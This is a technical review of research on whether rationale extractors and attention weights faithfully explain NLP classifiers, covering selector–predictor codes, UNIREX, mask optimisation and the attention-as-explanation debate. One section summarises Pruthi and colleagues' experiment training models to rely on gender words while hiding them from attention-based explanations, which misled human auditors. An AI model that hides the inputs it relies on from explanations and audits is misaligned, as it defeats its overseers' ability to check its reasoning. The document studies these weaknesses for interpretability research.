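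In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that training a selector and predictor jointly rewards selections that encode the label. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than input features, and that the penalty grows with every feature selected. The best selector then picks at most one feature per input, and the predictor can infer the class from that choice. A similar result holds when the label is uncertain. A 20-word review has about a million (2²⁰) possible selections, and the predictor can learn a different label probability for each.

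Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with L2X, a jointly trained selector and predictor, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel out of 784 in each image, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. An ordinary classifier that saw whole images reached 97.8%. Jethani and colleagues then trained a separate evaluator on random subsets of pixels, so it could not learn the code by which L2X's selections signaled the digit to its predictor. The evaluator's accuracy on the pixels L2X had selected was 11.4%, barely better than guessing. A new model trained on L2X's own selections would not have exposed the problem, because it could have learned the code too.

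Codes can also carry only part of the information. INVASE, another jointly trained method, scored 93.1% with its own predictor but 50.3% with the independent evaluator.

With joint training, rationales can also omit words that determine which other words matter. Suppose the first word of each review indicates whether the rating is for the plot or the acting. The selector can use that word to pick out the relevant comments and pass on only those, leaving the word out of every rationale. In synthetic data with such a controlling feature, the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, although it mattered in every example.

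### How a meaningless word becomes evidence

Jethani and colleagues experimented on images and synthetic numbers, but researchers have found the same problem in text. They call it degeneration when the selector picks only noise and the predictor still gets the label right. Liu and colleagues give an example that they describe as cherry-picked. A model correctly predicted that a review was positive about a beer's appearance, but its whole rationale was a full stop.

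A selector can accidentally create a correlation between a word and the label. Suppose 100 reviews, half of them positive, all contain "the", so the word's presence doesn't help predict the label. An untrained selector might pick "the" in 30 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. Among the texts where the predictor receives "the", 60% are positive, so it starts to use the word as weak evidence for a positive label. The selector then lowers its loss by picking "the" more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones, which strengthens the evidence. The correlation comes entirely from the selector, so cleaning the dataset would not remove it.

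To see how easily a predictor picks up such patterns, the 2025 study trained a selector with only the length and continuity penalties. It selected about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A different predictor, trained on full reviews, classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, so they seem to contain little sentiment. However, the second predictor had never seen fragments, so the comparison may understate how much sentiment they contain. The first predictor also did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had partly memorised its training data.

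Degeneration is the extreme case of what Liu and colleagues (2023) call rationale shift, in which the rationale's meaning drifts from the text's. A predictor can then do well on the rationales it receives and badly on full texts. Liu and colleagues trained five models with different settings on hotel reviews, and the models whose predictors did better on full texts also had selectors whose choices matched human highlights more closely.

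High task accuracy can hide the problem. In the 2025 experiments, the standard model labeled 97.5% of reviews of hotel service correctly, but its rationales had an F1 score of only 33.5 out of 100 against human highlights.

### Remedies for coded and degenerate rationales

One way to prevent a code is to stop the predictor from learning what the selector's choices mean. REAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, trains the predictor on random selections and uses that predictor to train the selector. On the digit images, its own predictor reached 93.8% and the independent evaluator 86.7% on the same selections. In the synthetic data, REAL-X always picked the controlling feature, but on one dataset about 11% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1% for INVASE.

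Other methods add a network to check the selection. In 3PLAYER, by Yu and colleagues (2019), an extra predictor is trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and the selector is trained to make that prediction less accurate. This should draw useful words into the rationale, but it doesn't keep noise out. DMR and A2R instead add a predictor that receives the full text or a softly weighted version of it, and they train the main predictor to give similar outputs. Liu and colleagues object that these extra networks learn alongside the selector and may pick up the same faults. Their method, DAR, first trains a predictor on full texts and then freezes it. The selector is trained to choose words that this frozen predictor also classifies correctly, which is unlikely to happen if it selects only a hyphen.

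The 2025 method, A2I, adds a second selector, called the attacker, which is trained to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat "the" as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select "the" from a negative one. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selects, which weakens the learned association between "the" and the positive label.

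The attacker could also find a real positive phrase in a negative review, but Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited damage to good rationales. Suppose "superb" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the selector picks it in the positive ones and the attacker in the negative ones. The predictor receives targets of 1 and 0.5 for the same word, and with equal weights it learns to predict their average, 0.75. If "superb" is rarer in negative reviews, the attacker finds it less often and the predicted probability rises above 0.75. A code word such as "the" appears everywhere, so its probability stays near 0.75. The selector therefore gets a lower loss by picking real evidence than by picking a code word.

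A2I's selections matched human highlights more closely than the standard model's in all nine main beer-review comparisons. With 10% of words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. For hotel service it rose from 33.5 to 47.1, with accuracy almost unchanged. The text experiments used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

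Agreement with human highlights is also an indirect test of these remedies. A selector that picked "Ellen Marsh" because the name predicted the label would score as badly as one that used "the" as a code. The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence. The attacker could usually reverse the standard model's predictions, but it succeeded only about half the time against a predictor trained to resist it.

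### Training an extractor to imitate another

An extractor can be trained to imitate an existing one without changing the classifier. *Learning to Explain* (Situ, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a method, L2E. L2E runs a trained classifier on the training texts, applies an existing extractor to each prediction, and stores the text, the predicted label and the token scores. A small Transformer then learns to predict the scores from the text and the label. The Transformer scores the tokens of a new text in one forward pass, without access to the classifier's internals.

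L2E doesn't copy the exact scores, because many extractors produce noisy ones. One version learns the ranking. For each pair of tokens, its loss is

pair loss = −log [exp(vₖ) / (exp(vᵢ) + exp(vⱼ))]

where v is L2E's score and k is whichever of tokens i and j has the larger absolute score from the original extractor. A 20-word text has 190 pairs, but a 500-word text has 124,750. For long texts, Situ and colleagues recommend a second version that sorts tokens into five groups, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and learns to predict each token's group.

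L2E took 0.15 seconds to explain 100 film reviews. The gradient method took 0.7 seconds, and the slowest of the six methods, a version of SHAP, took 1,135 seconds.

A model trained to imitate an extractor can outperform it. On SST, Situ and colleagues gave the classifier only the top 30% of words and checked whether it kept its label. With words from Kernel SHAP, which estimates its scores from random samples, the classifier kept its label 34% of the time, about as often as with random words (37%). With words from the L2E model trained on Kernel SHAP's scores, the rate was 70%, probably because learning from thousands of noisy explanations averaged out some of the noise. Imitation sometimes lowered the rate when the original extractor worked well. For layer-wise relevance propagation, it fell from 95% to 83%.

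L2E also marked words more consistently across similar texts, which Situ and colleagues count as an advantage. But a classifier can label two similar reviews for different reasons. If it relies on Ellen Marsh's name in a handful of reviews, an extractor that has learned which words usually matter may mark "superb" in those reviews too.

Chan and colleagues later ran L2E with integrated gradients as the original extractor. On SST, comprehensiveness was 0.012 and sufficiency 0.009, so the classifier's confidence hardly changed whether they deleted the marked words or kept only those words. These two results are hard to reconcile for short sentences, so they are weak evidence either for or against imitation.

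### The UNIREX loss

UNIREX, the framework by Chan and colleagues, trains an extractor and a classifier together but lets the classifier read the full text. Its loss has four parts:

loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The α values are weights that the researcher chooses. The plausibility loss compares the extractor's score for each token with the human highlight. The other two losses use the classifier's cross-entropy, CE, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class:

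comprehensiveness loss = max(−m_c, CE(full text) − CE(text without r)) + m_c

sufficiency loss = max(−m_s, CE(r alone) − CE(full text)) + m_s

Training averages both losses over several rationale lengths. It uses the correct class because the predicted class can change while the classifier is still learning.

The margins m_c and m_s stop the losses from falling without limit. In the invented example, the probabilities of 0.92 (full text), 0.55 (rationale deleted) and 0.88 (rationale alone) give cross-entropies of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.13. With both margins at 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.08 − 0.60 + 1 = 0.48 and the sufficiency loss is 0.13 − 0.08 + 1 = 1.05. The comprehensiveness loss reaches zero when the probability without the rationale falls to about 0.34, and lowering that probability further does not reduce the loss. Without the margin, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce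 the loss by another 4.6, which could outweigh the task loss.

### Which loss trains which part

Chan and colleagues test two architectures. In the first, the classifier and the extractor are separate Transformers. In the second, they share an encoder (the stack of layers that turns tokens into vectors), but each has its own small output head.

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses depend on the extractor's scores only through the choice of the top k% of tokens. If the last selected token scores 0.08 and the next token 0.05, raising the lower score to 0.06 leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero. When that score reaches 0.08, the selection changes abruptly and the gradient is undefined. These two losses therefore can't train the extractor through its scores.

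| Part of the model | Separate encoders | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's encoder | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | All four losses |
| Classifier's head | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
| Extractor's encoder | Plausibility | Same encoder as the classifier |
| Extractor's head | Plausibility | Plausibility |

With separate encoders, the extractor learns only from human highlights and gets no information about how the classifier works. The classifier learns to depend on the words the extractor marks, so any faithfulness comes from changing the classifier to fit the rationale. With a shared encoder, the two can influence each other through the encoder, but the extractor's head still learns only to reproduce human highlights.

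This could be useful if the classifier had relied on Ellen Marsh's name. Human annotators wouldn't highlight the name, so the extractor would learn to ignore it, and the additional losses would push the classifier towards words such as "superb". But if the classifier still relied partly on the name, the rationale would not show it.

An experiment on SST with fixed rationales shows how far the classifier can adapt. Chan and colleagues trained classifiers to treat random words, human highlights or the words that people had not highlighted as their rationales. Comprehensiveness was 0.171, 0.232 and 0.242 respectively, compared with 0.119 for an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients with three steps. Training made the classifiers depend on words chosen without reference to how the classifiers worked. It was less successful at making those words sufficient on their own. Sufficiency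 was 0.327 for random words and 0.357 for unhighlighted ones, both worse than the ordinary classifier's 0.258.

### Results on five datasets

The next table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for three models. The first is an ordinary classifier with integrated gradients. The second is a classifier that is trained with the UNIREX faithfulness losses and uses integrated gradients to choose the words. The third is UNIREX with a shared encoder and all four losses. The last two columns give agreement with human highlights, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) from 0 to 100.

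| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Trained with integrated gradients | Shared encoder | AUPRC, integrated gradients | AUPRC, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (review sentences) | 0.119 / 0.258 | 0.292 / 0.171 | 0.302 / 0.113 | 48.1 | 82.6 |
| Movies (full reviews) | 0.134 / 0.219 | 0.505 / 0.122 | 0.313 / 0.213 | 9.1 | 91.7 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.216 / 0.378 | 0.297 / 0.286 | 0.390 / 0.424 | 47.0 | 75.1 |
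| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.162 / 0.222 | 0.505 / −0.071 | 0.198 / 0.171 | 18.8 | 71.7 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.308 / 0.414 | 0.330 / 0.383 | 0.353 / 0.356 | 45.3 | 87.6 |

The shared encoder agrees far better with people on every dataset, but it is not consistently more faithful. It beats the classifier trained with integrated gradients on both faithfulness measures for SST and e-SNLI, and loses on both for Movies and MultiRC. Its lead in comprehensiveness on SST is only 0.010, while results varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 32.9% over the strongest earlier methods on a composite score that weights faithfulness, plausibility and task performance equally.

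The baseline is also weak because Chan and colleagues used only three steps for integrated gradients, to keep the amount of computation similar. With 1,000 steps, the ordinary SST classifier scored 0.278 and 0.195, much closer to the trained models. This took 1.88 seconds per text, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for the shared-encoder extractor. The clearest benefits of UNIREX are therefore speed and rationales that look like human ones.

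UNIREX also trains on the quantities used to evaluate it. With the shared encoder on SST, training on comprehensiveness alone gave a comprehensiveness of 0.350 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.310 (lower is better), while training on sufficiency alone gave 0.166 and 0.152. Each loss mainly improved its own score. A classifier may improve these scores by relying more on the marked words or by learning to react differently when words are missing, and the scores don't show which happened.

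Chan and colleagues also tested the models trained on SST on other datasets, where the faithfulness scores often stayed good even when the predictions got worse. On posts from a white supremacist forum, the shared-encoder model had a good sufficiency score of 0.062 but an F1 score of only 4.5 out of 100 for detecting hate speech. A rationale can be faithful to a useless prediction, although the test again scored faithfulness with the measures used in training.

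The UNIREX user study gives some independent evidence about plausibility. Five people saw 50 SST sentences with highlights and guessed which label the model had chosen. They were right 83.6% of the time with highlights from the separate-encoder version of UNIREX, and 41.2% of the time with highlights from A2R trained on human highlights. In "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R marked much the same words as people did but labelled the sentence positive. The human-looking highlights misled readers about the label, even though A2R's predictor had read only the selected words.

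Human highlights are expensive to collect, but UNIREX needs few of them. With highlights for 0.5% of the SST training sentences (about 35), both versions still reached an AUPRC of around 75.

### Searching for a mask for each text

Mask optimisation also tries to find words that are sufficient and comprehensive, but it trains no extractor and leaves the classifier unchanged. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, start a new search for every text. They give each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and mix its embedding x with the embedding b of a padding token, a blank that the classifier has learned to ignore:

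masked text = λ × x + (1 − λ) × b

complement = (1 − λ) × x + λ × b

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to raise the class score on the masked text, lower the score on the complement, and keep the average mask value small. The classifier's parameters stay fixed, so the classifier can't learn a code or adapt to the rationale.

Each word's mask weight also affects its neighbours, so that the mask favours phrases. The effect at distance d is the weight multiplied by exp(−d²/σ). With σ = 4, the next word receives 78% of the weight and the one after it 37%. With σ = 0.5, the next word receives 14%. The search adjusts σ separately for each word, with a penalty that encourages larger values, so the mask can change gradually in some places and sharply in others.

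Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on full-length film reviews with an ordinary BERT classifier. The method's rationales agreed with human highlights better than those of the other extractors they tried, with an F1 score of 0.473 against 0.436 for the next best. It scored 0.518 on comprehensiveness and 0.028 on sufficiency, but a sampling method based on Shapley values, which underlie SHAP, did better on both, at 0.728 and −0.015. The scores on these two measures are averages over 19 cuts from 5% to 95% of the words, so they aren't comparable with those for UNIREX.

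Removing the complement term from the objective lowered comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. Without the pressure towards smooth masks, comprehensiveness rose slightly from 0.518 to 0.535, but the method found far fewer of the phrases that people had marked.

Half-masked embeddings are unlike anything in real text, so the search may find a mixture that produces a high class score for reasons unrelated to the original words. Brinner and Zarrieß try to prevent this by smoothing the mask, adding random noise and setting some mask values to exactly 0 or 1 at each step.

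The search runs the classifier hundreds of times, so each text can take two to three minutes with BERT. At that speed, explaining the 1,599 training reviews in the Movies dataset once would take two to three and a half days. This speed may be acceptable for auditing a few important decisions, but is far too slow for use in a training loss.

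## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

Attention weights are the easiest rationales to collect, and by 2019 many papers were presenting them as explanations. Several research groups then tested this practice by changing the attention weights in trained classifiers and checking whether the predictions changed. Most of these experiments used recurrent networks, which were common before Transformers, so the results may not apply to BERT or larger models.

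The standard model in these experiments is a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions. After each word, it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state at each word therefore contains information about the words before and after it. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the output layer classifies the weighted average. Each word has only one attention weight, so researchers don't have to choose which layer's or head's weights to examine.

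### Agreement with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on seven two-class datasets, four question-answering datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, its weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. One was leave-one-out, the change in the output when a word is removed. The other was the absolute value of gradient times input, calculated with the attention weights held fixed.

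They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.40 means the two measures put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives results for some of the datasets, showing a range where the two classes had different values.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
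|---|---|---|---|
| SST (review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before attention combines them. Its much higher agreement suggests that the BiLSTM's low agreement comes mostly from mixing information between words. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

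Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so in a long review it depends heavily on the order of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was still higher than their agreement with attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the largest scores. It found correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB, 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 on pairs of questions. Attention may therefore be better at finding the few most important words than the values of τ suggest.

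Low agreement also can't show which measure is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports this objection from Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of extractors. Agreement is a valid test only if one of the measures is nearly perfect, and gradient times input is not.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a large weight. In one negative film review, where the word "waste" had received a large weight, shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006.

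Very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction when the hidden states carry similar evidence. In a two-class model, the output layer in effect gives each hidden state a score, and the logit is the attention-weighted average of these scores. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the evidence so evenly that three hidden states score 4.0, 3.8 and 4.2. Any attention weights then give a logit between 3.8 and 4.2, and a probability between 0.978 and 0.985.

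Suppose a model without mixing gives "superb" a score of 8, "drags" −4 and "the" 0. Attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, respectively, produce a logit of 4.4 and a probability of 0.99. Swapping the first two weights produces a logit of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17.

Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the negative review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction, so a reader shown the new weights would attribute the same output to a different word.

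The main exception was the Diabetes dataset. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record gave strong evidence.

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights by itself, and that a text might have several valid explanations.

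### Removing weights until the label changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the hidden states it averages, regardless of which words the information in those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models predicted ratings for reviews and topics for questions, with five or ten classes.

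Some of these models first combine words into sentences and then apply attention to the sentences. Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random sentence. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the highest-weighted sentence changed it. A high weight was a better guide than chance to which sentence affected the prediction, but the highest-weighted sentence was rarely decisive. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

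They then removed attention weights in ranked order, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and ranking by that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

For ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient alone needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. The two-class calculation above helps explain why. There, the gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight is the hidden state's score, and multiplying that score by the weight gives the state's contribution to the logit. Attention alone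 leaves out the score, much as it leaves out the length of the value vectors in a Transformer.

This gradient differs from gradient times input, which traces the output back to the word embeddings. The experiment shows that attention weights lack information that gradients can supply, but it doesn't test whether gradient times input finds the right words.

The number of attention weights that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on how much the model mixed information between words. In recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words, the predicted class often stayed the same until a large share of the weights had been removed. Models that mixed only neighbouring words needed fewer removals, and models with no mixing needed the fewest. In models with no mixing, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. If a recurrent network spreads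 the same evidence across many hidden states, there may be no small set whose removal changes the decision. Late changes would then be partly due to the network, although gradient rankings often found smaller sets than attention did.

### Whether the alternative weights are real alternatives

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute what the shuffled and adversarial weights prove. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. This gave them a great deal of freedom, since an IMDB review averages 179 words, and keeping one logit fixed while the weights sum to one imposes only two conditions on 179 weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

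Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on BiLSTMs. In the first, they trained a model with equal attention weights, and the F1 score on two news datasets barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. If a model does equally well without learned attention, shuffling its weights will have little effect, so these datasets can't be used to learn what attention does in a model that depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests. Their result weakens any general conclusion drawn from those datasets, but it doesn't make the attention weights good rationales there.

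The second test trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, they produced similar attention weights. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease varied widely between runs, so the very different adversarial weights for those patients seem less surprising. An auditor who retrained the same classifier could therefore see different highlights, although these might differ because the retrained classifier uses different words.

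In the third test, a simpler model that processes each word separately used the BiLSTM's attention weights. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model. The table gives F1 scores, including those for weights from the adversary in the fourth test.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
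|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that attention picks out words that are useful for the task, and it counts against the weights being arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be useful to one model without having driven another's prediction. The simple model also received the weights at test time from a BiLSTM that had read the whole text, so the weights could have carried hints about the BiLSTM's answer, as a selector's choices can.

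The fourth test looked for a real alternative by training one adversarial model for a whole dataset, with the loss

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are from the original model. On all four datasets, the adversary reached an average divergence of more than 0.4 with an F1 score within 0.01 of the original's. On IMDB it reached 0.615 with no loss of F1. Pushing it to 0.691, almost the maximum, reduced F1 to 0.888, which is close to the score with equal weights. On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690.

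A trained model can therefore use very different attention weights, but not as freely as the search on individual texts had suggested. The adversary's weights also guided the simple model much less well than the original weights did, except on Anemia, where the two sets of weights were closer than on the other datasets. Even this test doesn't refute the original model's weights, because the adversary learned its own hidden states and may process the text differently. Both sets of weights could correctly describe their own models.

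Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply undermines the inference that attention means nothing because other weights give the same output. The weak correlations with gradients and the late changes of decision still stand, since neither depends on adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether a user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the adversarial results should concern anyone hoping for "one true, faithful interpretation".

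### Training a model to hide the words it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether somebody could deliberately train a model to rely on certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the task loss:

penalty = −λ × ln(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the forbidden words receive half of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

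One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, with gender words such as "she" and "Mr." forbidden. The researchers removed most female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, which made gender a useful clue. Other tasks depended even more on the forbidden words. In the sentiment task, for example, the researchers attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade all the words of the review. The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of attention on the forbidden words.

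| Task | Model | Trained without the forbidden words | Ordinary training | Trained with the penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% / 50.3% | 96.7% / below 0.01% |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% / 13.9% | 97.2% / below 0.001% |
| Gender of the subject | BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / below 0.001% |
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% / 77.7% | 61.0% / 0.07% |
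| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% / 59.0% | 90.6% / below 0.001% |
| Reference letters | BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% / 4.9% | 74.2% / below 0.01% |

A model that beats the accuracy possible without the forbidden words must still be using them. By that standard, the deception worked in most cases with almost no loss of accuracy, and on the sentiment task it worked better with BERT than with the BiLSTM. The result is less clear for the reference letters, where the forbidden items were the student's rank and percentile. The penalised BiLSTM did no better there than one trained without those items, so it may have stopped using them.

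The models used the pronouns despite giving them little attention, and did so in more than one way. The BiLSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring hidden states before applying attention. When Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified the subject's gender more than 99% of the time. A simpler model that did not mix information between words instead learned larger vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small attention weights. Setting the pronouns' attention to zero in this model reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

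They also showed three graduate students highlights from BiLSTM occupation models, with 50 examples for each kind of attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with the penalised model, although the penalised model was about as accurate and still used gender. The students rated how well the highlights captured the model's reasons at 3.00 out of 4 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for the penalised model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial attention also hid the influence of gender completely, but it scored only 1.00 because it often put nearly all its weight on a single uninformative word. The students agreed almost perfectly, but three participants are too few for precise percentages.

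These experiments show that a model can use a word while giving it little attention, so an auditor who relies on attention has to know how the model was trained. They don't show that ordinary training hides which words a model uses. Without the penalty, the BiLSTM put half its attention on gender words, and the students noticed this. But a developer may create a similar pressure without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by adding a loss that moves attention towards human highlights.

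### Matching the extractor to the question

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that the debate overlooked the fact that gradient-based and other attribution methods already exist to identify which input words mattered most for a prediction. Most papers that present attention as an explanation are meant to give model developers this information. Attribution methods follow the whole calculation from the input embeddings to the output, while attention describes one step, after the network may already have mixed information from different words. Attention's low compute requirement isn't much of an advantage, since gradients also take little compute and need one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

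Bastings and Filippova's argument is a strong reason to prefer the right type of method, but it doesn't establish that any particular attribution method is accurate, and they don't endorse one. Gradient times input depends on the whole network, yet it did no better than random scores in the verb test on GPT-2. Bastings and Filippova also point out that a list of word scores explains very little about a deep network, even if every score is correct.

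Attention remains useful for other purposes. Researchers have to examine an attention head's weights to learn what it does, and some have found heads with recognisable roles. Bastings and Filippova also cite a study by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which people completed a task faster with attention trained on human input than with random or ordinary attention.

The results also depend on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) objected that most experiments in the debate used models that read a single text, where attention may be unnecessary. Translation models get much worse with equal attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues found the same on English-to-German translation, where equal weights reduced the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. Yet a model trained to give little attention to the matching source words still scored 20.6, so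 attention was useful even when it did not focus on the words a reader would expect. Ding and colleagues, cited by Bastings and Filippova, also found that attribution methods match words between languages more accurately than attention does.

### Training attention to be more faithful

If similar hidden states make attention uninformative, making them less similar should make attention more informative. Mohankumar and colleagues measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean. A value near 1 means the vectors all point in almost the same direction. Ordinary LSTMs had values from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets, compared with 0.30 or less for random vectors in the same space.

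One remedy removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. The other, the Diversity LSTM, adds conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Removing hidden states in order of attention then changed decisions sooner, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. Attention also agreed better with gradients on most datasets. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI sentence pairs.

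On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens. The Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1%. Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's highlights in 72.3% of Yelp examples and 62.2% of SNLI examples, but this is evidence that the highlights are plausible, not that they are faithful. The Diversity LSTM was usually only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, with 80.0% against 81.8% on SST, but on questions about CNN articles its accuracy was 58.2% against 63.1%.

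Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, took a different approach. Their method, task scaling, learns a score for each word in the vocabulary that doesn't depend on context:

text vector = sum over i of (hidden state i × attention weight i × word score i)

They tested it on five datasets with five types of network, including BERT, by deleting words from the input in order of importance until the predicted class changed. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete, so lower is better. The column for gradient times input averages their separate results for each dataset and attention formula.

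| Network | Attention | Attention × its gradient | Gradient times input | Attention × its gradient, with task scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 52% | 73% | 29% |
| LSTM | 56% | 44% | 41% | 20% |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 57% | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| Convolutional network | 45% | 27% | 31% | 16% |
| No mixing between words | 41% | 17% | 22% | 15% |

Task scaling helped mainly when attention was combined with its gradient. For plain attention, the share fell only from 59% to 46% on BERT and rose slightly on the network without mixing. This is probably because task scaling makes each word's contribution depend partly on the word score, which is included in the gradient with respect to the attention weight but not in the weight itself.

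The last column also describes a different model from the others, because task scaling changes the classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that gradient times input and other extractors usually did better on the modified models too. Some of the gain therefore comes from a classifier that is easier to explain. Neither task scaling nor the Diversity LSTM can give a better rationale for a classifier that is already trained and deployed.

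### Transformers and large language models

In that table, plain attention did worse on BERT than on any other network, as one would expect if mixing is the main problem. Gradient times input did even worse than attention on BERT, although it beat attention on the other four networks. Layer normalisation may be part of the reason, since it makes gradient times input scores cancel out. LSTM experiments are therefore not a reliable basis for preferring gradients in the Transformers that most training experiments use.

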